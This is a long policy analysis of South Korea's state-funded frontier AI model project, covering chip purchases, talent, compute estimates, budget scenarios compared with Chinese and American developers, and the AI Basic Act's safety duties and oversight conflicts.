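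Counting tokens is a bad way to manage such a purchase, since a supplier can cheaply reach a trillion with text that adds nothing. The ministry could first buy small samples, train small models with and without them, and pay according to the improvement. It has little experience at this scale, as the corresponding data budget was 30 billion won in 2026 and will rise almost 27-fold in a year. For the contest, the ministry arranged 8.7 billion won of shared material, including problem sets, textbooks and lecture videos (강, 2026, *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지*).

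### The people to use it

The state is providing 25 billion won, about $19 million, to train specialists and spending 154 times as much on chips. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few leading researchers packages worth more than $100 million each, more than five times the entire training budget.

Korea does not need many people at that price, so a better comparison is a strong team on more ordinary pay. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model listed about 200 contributors. Paying 200 people an average of 500 million won (about $370,000) a year would cost 100 billion won, four times the talent line. The rest would have to come from the private investors or other parts of the company's budget.

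The team's payroll would probably be money well spent. On the earlier estimate, the new chips lose about 720 billion won in value a year, so a team that got 14% more useful work out of them would cover its entire payroll. Motif's results suggest that Korean teams can differ in skill by more than that.

Recruiting top researchers is harder than funding their salaries. In its February 2025 AI plan, the government acknowledged a shortage of advanced researchers and said the top 1% were difficult to attract to Korea. Only Upstage accepted the contest's offer of recruitment money, about $1.4 million per team. The other teams may have had enough people or may have doubted that the sum would persuade anyone to move.

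Emigration data support this. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that Korea lost a net 0.36 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024. Many Koreans do not use LinkedIn, so the exact rate is uncertain. The Bank of Korea estimated in December 2025 that about 16% of Korea's AI specialists worked abroad. It also found that AI skills raised pay by about 6% in Korea and 25% in the United States.

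A large cluster may itself attract researchers, since few places outside the biggest laboratories let them run experiments on thousands of chips. This advantage of concentration is limited to the people the lead developer hires. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif, having been eliminated, may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power. They also heard that the contest's experts had worried about foreign investors moving Motif's technology abroad. If they had, eliminating the company may have made that outcome more likely.

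An industry official told Nam that the contest had expanded the domestic talent pool, and LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif all have engineers who have trained a large model from start to finish. No single team can spare 200 of them, so the lead developer will probably need people from several rivals. Shares in the company could persuade some to move. Temporary transfers would be easier to arrange, but researchers who expect to return to a competitor have a reason to hold back their best ideas.

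### Earlier Korean consortiums

Korea has pooled research successfully before. In the early 1980s it depended on foreign telephone exchanges, and households could wait a year or more for a line. Between 1982 and 1986, the state institute now called the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) led development of a digital exchange, the TDX-1, which cost about 24 billion won. Four manufacturers contributed engineers, shared the design and produced the equipment. The public telephone company financed the work and bought the exchanges.

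In 1986 ETRI, Samsung, Hyundai, Goldstar (now LG) and Seoul National University began a joint project to develop a four-megabit DRAM, the generation of memory chip that Japanese companies were then working on. The project cost about $110 million over three years, and the government paid 57% of it. The members shared basic research, but each company kept its own engineers, designs and factory. Samsung tried two rival ways of building the memory cell before choosing one, and had a working chip in early 1988, about six months behind the Japanese leaders.

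These projects show that Korean competitors can work together on a difficult technology and catch up quickly. They differ from the frontier project in three important ways:

- **The target stood still.** Engineers knew what a digital exchange had to do, and a four-megabit chip either stored four megabits or failed. The best AI model of 2028 does not exist yet.
- **Customers were waiting.** The telephone company had promised to buy the exchanges, and memory chips sold on a world market to anyone who needed them. The frontier company has no committed buyer.
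- **Several companies made the product.** If Samsung's chip had failed, Hyundai and Goldstar could have continued. The frontier project will have one lead developer.

A less successful example is WiBro, a wireless internet standard that ETRI and Samsung developed with government support. It worked, and Korean operators launched it in 2006, ahead of most of the world. But most foreign operators chose a rival standard, LTE, and the last Korean service closed at the end of 2018 after peaking at about a million subscribers. The main danger for a national AI model is also that it meets its technical goals but is of limited use because the rest of the market has moved on.

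The successful precedents therefore support sharing costly research and equipment more than relying on a single producer. A closer copy of the DRAM project would share one cluster and one data purchase, and several companies would build products from the resulting model. The ministry could still require this in the investment contract. In July, Kim and Han reported speculation about a national consortium that would include universities and government research institutes.

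### Fears for small firms and basic research

After the budget vote, several people said the money might not reach those who needed it. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads the National AI Research Hub, feared that fundamental technology would get too little investment. He asked the government to support young researchers as well as try to catch up with today's leaders. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chairman of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, thought software companies would notice little benefit from the budget. Chae wanted the government to help small companies use existing AI services, because building their own systems would cost too much.

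Budgets for other AI research programs are also rising. According to 장, funding for leading young AI researchers increases from 34 billion to 54 billion won, and funding for a program on ambitious next-generation AI from 7 billion to 16 billion. The number of AI-focused universities grows from 18 to 67, but their combined budget rises only from 118 billion to 185 billion won, so the average per university falls from about 6.6 billion to 2.8 billion. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that spending on advanced technology other than AI grows by 15.8%.

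The fear is more justified for chips. The 3.85 trillion won is next year's funding for the budget line that paid for the 2026 purchase, which the ministry made to support Korean AI developers in general. If the lead developer receives every chip bought under that line in 2027, everyone else will get no new chips from it, down from 9,704. The frontier project will also borrow 7,000 existing chips. If those come from the two earlier rounds, about 15,700 will remain for other users. The leased chips may also lead to further competition between the project and university laboratories.

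The government can reply that small companies rarely need the newest chips, and that a strong Korean model would help them more than a small share of a cluster. Whether it would depends on the model's price and license, which the ministry has not set. The model would also do little for basic researchers, who need to train their own models and study how they work.

Ko Byoung-chul's proposal to reserve GPUs for small companies and universities would address both groups at little cost to the project. If the ministry set aside 10% of the new chips, the earlier formula gives the lead developer a delay of

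log(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 0.07 years

or a little under four weeks. In return, 1,000 of the newest chips would be available to people who might find a better method, including some whom the lead developer would never have hired.

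## Whether the money can buy a competitive model

Chips take most of the state's money, so the natural starting point is how large a model 10,000 of them could train.

### What 10,000 chips can train

A cluster's training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

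The peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits a chip works faster but rounds more coarsely, which can spoil the training. For one Rubin GPU, Nvidia lists 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly at 8 bits, so that is a reasonable base case. With a utilization of 35% and a run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the cluster performs

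10,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 280 times the training compute of SK Telecom's A.X K2. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the base case | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| 16-bit precision | 1.1 |
| 4-bit precision | 9.5 |
| 17% utilization | 2.3 |
| 9,100 chips, after a 10% price rise | 4.3 |
| 5,000 chips, if the ministry splits the purchase between two sites | 2.4 |
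| 180 days | 9.5 |

A utilization of 35% is probably optimistic at 8 bits. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of chip time to train V3, according to *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research reports. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Vera Rubin racks have much faster links, but the Korean team will be running a cluster of this size for the first time. It is therefore safer to assume a range of 17% to 35%, which gives 2.3 to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 90-day run, than to use the higher figure alone.

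Training for longer helps only up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. Extending the run from 90 to 180 days doubles its compute but delays the model by three months, for a net gain of about two months on the frontier. Another 90 days increases compute by only 50%, equal to three months of frontier growth, and the extra three-month delay cancels that gain. Epoch AI likewise finds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

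### How that compares with leading models

The table compares the Korean run with other models. The figures for Motif and the Chinese models are based on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and its row is based on the assumption that Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek.

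| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 50 |
| Korean frontier model, 90-day run | 2028 at the earliest | 23–48 |

Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It calls the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the largest known. The GPT-5 figure comes from *Power & grid demand*, a site that republishes Epoch's database. The site lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the figure in an older Epoch list, so any single estimate for a closed model could be far off. American companies no longer publish these numbers, and the biggest runs of 2026 may be much larger than Grok 4's.

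The comparison with China is more encouraging than the size of the budget suggests. A 90-day run on the Korean cluster would use 11 to 23 times the compute estimated for Kimi K3. The Chinese figures leave out post-training, which could add a lot of compute, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

The developer would struggle to use so much compute on pretraining. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would need about 370 trillion tokens to use even the lower compute figure, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used. A more sensible plan would be to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster could finish that in about 23 days at 17% utilization. Korea would therefore probably have enough chips to pretrain a model on the scale of the best Chinese open models of 2026.

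More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. GPT-5 used roughly an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes both Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

#### The cluster beside the largest sites

Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs would draw about 25 megawatts based on Nvidia's specifications, which put 40,000 in a 100-megawatt site, or 28 megawatts based on the rack figures used earlier. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that Musk's company built, could supply 946 megawatts to its computing hardware, so Korea's cluster would draw about 3% as much. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* shows that by November Colossus 2 had fallen to second place, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch expects about one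 in five of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

Comparing clusters by power understates the Korean cluster's computing capacity because its chips are newer. One Rubin GPU has nearly nine times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so 10,000 Rubins equal about 88,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so the Korean cluster is about 6% of its size. A single site often runs many jobs at once, so its largest training run may use much less than its full capacity.

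It is better to compare a national effort with a developer's total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The Korean developer would therefore begin its main run in late 2027 with slightly less computing power than OpenAI had four years earlier.

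A closer match is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China. It has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, but it needs 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Korea has budgeted about $2.9 billion for slightly more computing power. Huawei's cost includes buildings and power equipment, which the Korean figure probably does not, but Korea still gains a great deal from being allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips.

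### What the final run leaves out

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to final runs, which produce the released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, based on estimates, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, based on the two Chinese developers' stock market filings. Without video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

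The remaining 80% to 90% goes to small-scale experiments that test designs and data, synthetic training text, and models that the company never releases. If the Korean developer divided a year of chip time the same way, it would have 35 to 82 days for final runs, with a best guess of 45. That would leave 0.9 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute a year for released models, still well above the estimates for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

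Some large runs also fail. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Epoch estimated Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would take 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Meta later discussed abandoning it. If a run of that size failed, the Korean cluster would need 10 to 20 days to repeat it, but engineers would spend months finding out what went wrong.

Post-training uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating attempts one token at a time, so Denain and Wu assume much lower chip utilization for this stage. Post-training can also involve many separate runs. For example, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4, and Motif and Upstage did the same for their own models.

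The state's three budget lines don't cover research staff or electricity, which together would cost about 155 billion won a year on the earlier estimates. The payroll estimate assumed average pay of about $370,000, only slightly more than the roughly $350,000 that *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Korea can probably hire a strong domestic team on that payroll but could not outbid the American companies for experienced people.

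Serving users also takes computing power. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs ten Rubin GPUs just to hold one copy. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If the Korean developer did the same on one cluster, it would halve the chip time available for its next model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 was not cheap, unlike DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that made Chinese AI famous for low prices. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.

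### What other developers spend

In the table, the Korean figures are one-time investments, while the others are annual spending.

| Developer | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | 2026 | All computing |
| Anthropic | about $40 billion | Third quarter of 2026, as an annual rate | Computing and infrastructure |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Computing for research and development |
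| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Computing for research and development |
| Frontier project, state money | $3.5 billion | One time | Chips, data and training specialists |
| Frontier project, equal match | $7.0 billion | One time | Undecided |
| Frontier project, Park Jeong-ha's figure | $11.7 billion | One time | Undecided |

The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the rates in the table, OpenAI spends as much as the state's whole contribution in 26 days, and Anthropic does so in 32. Park's total of nearly 16 trillion won would last OpenAI 85 days. These comparisons are a little unfair to Korea, since about half of OpenAI's computing serves customers that the Korean developer doesn't have. The state's contribution equals about seven weeks of OpenAI's research spending.

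The gap is also widening quickly. Anthropic's projected revenue and losses for 2025, which Epoch AI cites from The Information, imply that it spent $9.7 billion in total that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing alone. Customers pay for much of this spending. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026).

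Korea looks well funded compared with the smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai mostly rent their chips, so the fair comparison is between their spending and the yearly cost of owning Korea's chips. By the earlier estimate, the 10,000 GPUs lose about 720 billion won ($540 million) in value a year. This is two and a half times Z.ai's spending and nearly four times MiniMax's, although both companies have probably increased their spending since 2025.

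DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developers Korea most wants to match, do not publish comparable accounts, but revenue gives a rough idea of what the Chinese industry can afford. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That would be on the order of $10 billion a year, far more than the Korean developer can expect, and some of the six belong to groups that can spend well beyond their AI revenue.

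### The Chinese precedent

The best reason for optimism is that Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with much less money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and came second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models also held the top five places at one point in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models.

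Epoch AI finds that, across many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

#### The $5.6 million model

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3, often cited by people who think Korea can match it, covers only 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of securing the chips.

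Denain and Wu's shares give a rough correction. If final runs took between 12.3% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, and V3 was its only large run that year, the computing budget behind it was

5.6 ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million to 5.6 ÷ 0.123 ≈ $46 million

V4 Pro took about three times as much compute. At the same cost per operation, its final run would have cost $16 million, and a year of research computing would have cost between $73 million and $134 million. The $5.6 million claim is therefore badly wrong as a budget for building a frontier model, but Korea could afford several times these larger amounts, so the Chinese approach is still within the project's means.

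#### Whether Korea can use the same methods

*Keeping up with the GPTs* identifies three ways a developer with little computing power can keep up with its rivals: inventing better methods, copying theirs, or training on the output of their models.

A smaller developer's only chance of overtaking the leaders is to invent new methods. Motif's modified attention mechanism is evidence that Korean developers can invent them. But experiments also need chips, and most of the major advances, including reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty of chips.

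Copying other developers' designs is cheap, and Korean teams already use some from DeepSeek. But even a team that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving their models.

Distillation probably helps most. By the essay's rough estimate, it can cut compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also needs little data, since about four billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

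American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors, a restriction that a private Chinese company may be more willing to ignore. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. A company partly owned by the Korean state could hardly break such terms while the Korean government was asking the US government for access to the same models. It could distill open-weight Chinese models where their licenses allow it, but a developer that relies mainly on distilling Kimi K3 will find it hard to catch up with that model's successor.

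Korea also lacks China's experience. DeepSeek had built several generations of models before V4, so its engineers already knew which ideas had failed. The Korean teams have each trained one or two large models, mostly with about a tenth of V4's compute.

#### The new limits on remote chips

Chinese developers' access to advanced chips became less secure in November 2026. Export controls had long kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but companies there could still rent them in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

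The rule matters because Chinese chips are a poor substitute. Epoch AI (2026) infers from job postings that Chinese laboratories often use these chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' November article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At yearly intervals, it would release one successor to Kimi K3 by January 2028, rather than the three it would release at six-month intervals. Korea's target could therefore advance much more slowly than it has so far.

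Korea would gain less than this suggests, because its developers rely on the same Chinese releases for designs and training data. The US government may also grant licenses, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls.

### Three budgets and what they could reach by 2028

If the ministry chooses a developer in March 2027 and the new cluster is ready in the autumn, a 90-day training run would end around the start of 2028. Post-training and testing would take at least a few more months, so a release around the middle of 2028 is realistic.

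The table compares three budgets, on the assumption that private investors spend 85% of their money on chips at the state's price and the rest on staff, power and hosting. The range for training compute reflects utilization of 17% to 35%. The last row uses Epoch AI's late 2025 estimate that, on current trends, the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s.

| | State money only | Equal match | Park Jeong-ha's figure |
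|---|---|---|---|
| Total (trillion won) | 4.7 | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| Vera Rubin GPUs | 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 34,000 |
| Power for computing (megawatts) | 28 | 56 | 94 |
| Compute of a 90-day run (10²⁶ FLOP) | 2.3–4.8 | 4.6–9.5 | 7.9–16 |
| Largest run elsewhere in late 2027, as a multiple of Korea's | 28 | 14 | 8 |

**With state money only**, the developer would have to find at least 250 billion won for staff and electricity by the end of 2028. It could take this from the data budget or buy about 650 fewer chips. The final run would still be respectable, with compute between two projections for the best Chinese run by mid-2028. That run will use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Chinese training compute grows fivefold a year from the Kimi K3 estimate, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ if chip shortages hold growth to two and a half times a year.

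This budget's weakness is that everything has to work the first time. One cluster would have to run the experiments, the final training run and post-training, and also serve the first users. A likely result is a model six to nine months behind the best Chinese open-weight model and more than a year behind the American leaders. That would leave Korea roughly where it stood in November 2026, though competing would cost much more.

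**An equal private match** would double the chips and pay for the team. The developer could continue its experiments during the final run, and could recover from one failure and still finish that year. A model three to six months behind China's best is plausible. Ryu's target of a model close behind the Chinese ones assumed a "corresponding" private investment, so this is the budget to judge it by, and it looks ambitious but reasonable.

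At Park's figure, Korea would come within about a factor of eight of the largest American training run. Many Chinese developers have worked at a similar disadvantage, and they have trailed the United States by seven months on average. With a very good team, Korea could match the best Chinese model. However, the cluster would need 94 megawatts, and the ministry has not yet named a site even for 28 megawatts.

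The chance of success is a matter of judgment, but reasonable estimates for producing a model within six months of the best Chinese open-weight one in mid-2028 seem to be about 20% with state money only, 40% with an equal match and 50% with the largest budget. Going from an equal match to the largest budget adds little because, at that level of spending, people, data and time limit the project more than chips do. If private investors did put in 11 trillion won, the developer would probably do better to buy 20,000 chips in 2027 and keep the remaining 6 trillion won or so for a second cluster in 2029.

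### The dispute over scale

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that Korea would be paying to come third. American companies can run far more copies of their best models to speed up their research. *Keeping up with the GPTs* warns that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing stays the same. A Korean model that met Ryu's target in 2028 could then be much further behind the frontier than a model with the same ranking is today.

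The ministry replied that it never set out to match the Americans, 안 reported. Its narrower goal is a model near the Chinese level, and the calculations above mostly suggest that this is achievable. The project's budget is tiny compared with OpenAI's but large compared with what some Chinese developers have spent, and Korea can buy chips that those developers cannot.

The ministry also has a good argument against waiting, if the country intends to compete at all. Epoch finds that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continues, a position relative to the frontier that costs 4.7 trillion won to reach in 2027 would cost about 16 trillion won in 2028.

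But the same growth continues after Korea starts. To keep its position for another two years, the project would need 16 trillion won in 2028 and 58 trillion in 2029, the latter about 7% of the 2027 state budget. A Korean government is unlikely to spend that much on one AI model, and the developer could not expect nearly enough revenue to cover it.

Korea can avoid that bill only if it measures itself against China and Chinese spending grows much more slowly than American spending. The new chip rule makes slower Chinese spending more likely, but Washington could relax it, and Chinese chipmakers will eventually improve. The ministry should therefore decide before it invests how much a second model may cost and how far behind China would make it stop.

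## Safety duties and control over the finished model

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets safety duties for the developers of very large models. Officials called these duties a legislative first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The European Union had applied similar duties since August 2025 and California since the start of 2026, though Korea may well be the first country to have them.

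### When the duties apply

The Act and its enforcement decree set three conditions, and Article 32 covers only AI that meets all of them. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, listed them in comments to the science ministry on 24 August 2026:

1. The cumulative compute used for training is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The AI uses state-of-the-art technology.
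3. It risks a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The threshold is a total number of operations, although some English summaries wrongly give it as operations per second. The government could hardly argue that a frontier model fails the second condition. A model that can find flaws in the software of banks and power companies probably meets the third.

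Whether the safety duties will apply is uncertain because the model may not reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the earlier estimates, the project's 10,000 chips could reach it in 19 to 39 days, and a full 90-day run would use 2.3 to 4.8 times that much compute. But the more sensible plan, a model with 200 billion active parameters, needs only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. Whether the duties apply would then depend on what other compute counts toward the threshold.

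The ministry addressed this in the draft of a notice, which is a binding rule that fills in the details of the Act. Under the draft that BSA reviewed, developers must count all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning. They may leave out computing that did not materially improve the model, which would probably exclude failed runs. The smaller plan would cross the threshold if data preparation and post-training added 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two thirds as much as pretraining. That is plausible for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The finished model will probably fall under Article 32, but a developer could stay below the threshold if it wanted to.

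None of the models in the foundation model contest comes close to the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which used the most compute of those with published figures, reached 2% of it. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was close to the American leaders in July, reached only about a fifth of it by the earlier estimate.

Critics object to both the use of a compute threshold and its level. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US technology think tank, calls compute thresholds blunt and favors oversight based on how systems perform. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ministry set the figure high to limit the law's reach. Both objections have merit. Kimi K3 is very capable but falls below the threshold, and the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover both Kimi K3 and the Korean model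 under either training plan.

### What the developer must do

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the science minister, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). Article 32 does not require the ministry's approval before release.

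The ministry published guidelines on the day the Act took effect. They explain how to assess foreseeable risks, handle incidents and submit results, but are only a reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*.

Under the draft notice, a developer would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it and describe its first countermeasures within seven days of that report. Within 15 days of the first report, it would have to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat. BSA objected that the 24-hour deadline is much shorter than deadlines abroad. California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

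BSA also complained that the draft does not say whether the reporting deadline runs from when a developer suspects an incident or from when it confirms one. That objection is stronger than the one about speed, because a short first report takes little work, and if a model is helping someone break into hospitals, the government needs to know the same day.

Other duties in the Act do not depend on compute. If the developer offers a chatbot, it must tell users they are dealing with AI and label the model's output. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" uses, which include medical devices, loan decisions and eligibility for public services, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A company offering such a service must arrange human supervision and keep records of its safety measures for five years.

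### Weak penalties

If a company breaks the rules, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The maximum fine is less than a tenth of the budgeted price of one of the project's chips.

A suspension that left the chips idle for three months would waste about 180 billion won of their value, 6,000 times the maximum fine. A developer that cared only about money would ignore the order and pay the fine. In practice, a company that depends on the state for capital and contracts would probably obey, mainly to keep that support.

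The ministry has also suspended fines and most investigations for at least a year from January 2026. Shin & Kim report that during this period the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, before the project starts. The ministry would have to extend it by about 17 months to cover a release in mid-2028.

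The investment contract could do more than the Act. The ministry could require specific safety tests, hold back part of the money until the model passes them, and require the state's consent as a shareholder before the model is released. The ministry will have the most bargaining power before it signs.

### The AI Safety Institute

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides its legal basis. The institute studies risks, develops tests and helps developers meet their duties under Article 32, but it cannot fine a company or block a release.

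정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reported after a visit that the institute was still building a national system for evaluating AI safety in October 2026. The institute does not appear to have published results for any of the contest's models. The safety tests in the contest's August evaluation came from the National Information Society Agency instead.

On 17 June the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to cooperate on the safety of frontier models and on high-risk fields, according to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026). Working on OpenAI's models would be good preparation because they are well ahead of anything Korean developers have built.

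The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, sees a broader public role for it. He told ZDNet Korea in November that a country moving to an AI society needs somewhere for people to take the new worries this brings. The goal is reasonable, but a small institute may struggle to serve the public and examine a frontier model at the same time.

The ministry's general position is that Korea should develop AI responsibly rather than slow down. Bae argued for this in September, according to Seoul Shinmun. The trade newspaper Electronic Times called this approach "safe acceleration" in 정 (2026), *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*. As of 6 December, the ministry does not appear to have said which safety tests the frontier model must pass, how the developer must protect the weights, whether it may publish them, or whether the armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the model.

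### The state as owner and regulator

The science ministry will arrange the state's equity investment in the lead developer, receive the developer's safety reports and decide whether to order it to stop. The AI Basic Act already combines promotion with regulation. Its official English version has 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, followed by ten on ethics and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The investment will also give the state a financial interest in one of the companies the ministry regulates.

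Suppose tests two weeks before launch show that the model can write working attacks on common banking software. The developer proposes a filter that blocks most such requests, but the testers want three more months. If the state owns half the company, the public bears half of the 180 billion won lost to idle chips during the delay. The minister who has to decide has also told the Assembly that the project must succeed.

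The conflict could also affect less visible decisions. The ministry writes the notice on how to count compute, so it could decide whether its own company has any duties under Article 32 when a model is near the threshold. It could also extend the grace period.

There is a case for the state being both regulator and shareholder. A large shareholder can negotiate access to training logs and internal test results that a regulator normally sees only if the company submits them. The state could also use its vote or a contractual veto to delay a release without proving a violation. Because the maximum fine under the law is only 30 million won, the ministry may have more control as an owner than as a regulator.

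But a shareholder's veto protects the public only if the official who holds it is willing to use it. Korea faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Until 2011, the ministry then responsible for science both promoted nuclear research and regulated reactor safety. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the government moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. In May 2013, the commission ordered a state-controlled operator to shut down two reactors because suppliers had forged test certificates for safety cables. A Korean regulator can therefore act against a state-owned business if another body is responsible for that business.

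The ministry could copy this arrangement without a new agency. The finance ministry or the Korea Development Bank could hold the shares, and a body outside the science ministry could decide on suspensions. The Safety Institute could run the tests, but it is not fully independent either, because its host, ETRI, is a research institute under the science ministry and might join the winning consortium. A foreign safety institute could repeat the most important tests, and publishing the results would make bad ones harder to hide.

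### Whether to publish the weights

Chinese developers gained users around the world largely by letting anyone download their models. LG and Upstage have also published the weights of their contest models. Deciding whether to publish the frontier model's weights is harder because the government wants the model to find software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

The best argument for publishing the model is that Korea wants others to use it. Foreign customers will want the same protection from Korean decisions that Korea wants from American ones, and a model they can download provides it. Publication would also help universities and small companies that get none of the new chips, and let outside researchers look for faults the developer missed.

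The main objection to publishing a model is that it can't be undone. Users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a modest amount of further training. If a published model caused an incident, the developer could file all three reports on time and still be unable to stop the next attack. The company would also lose sales.

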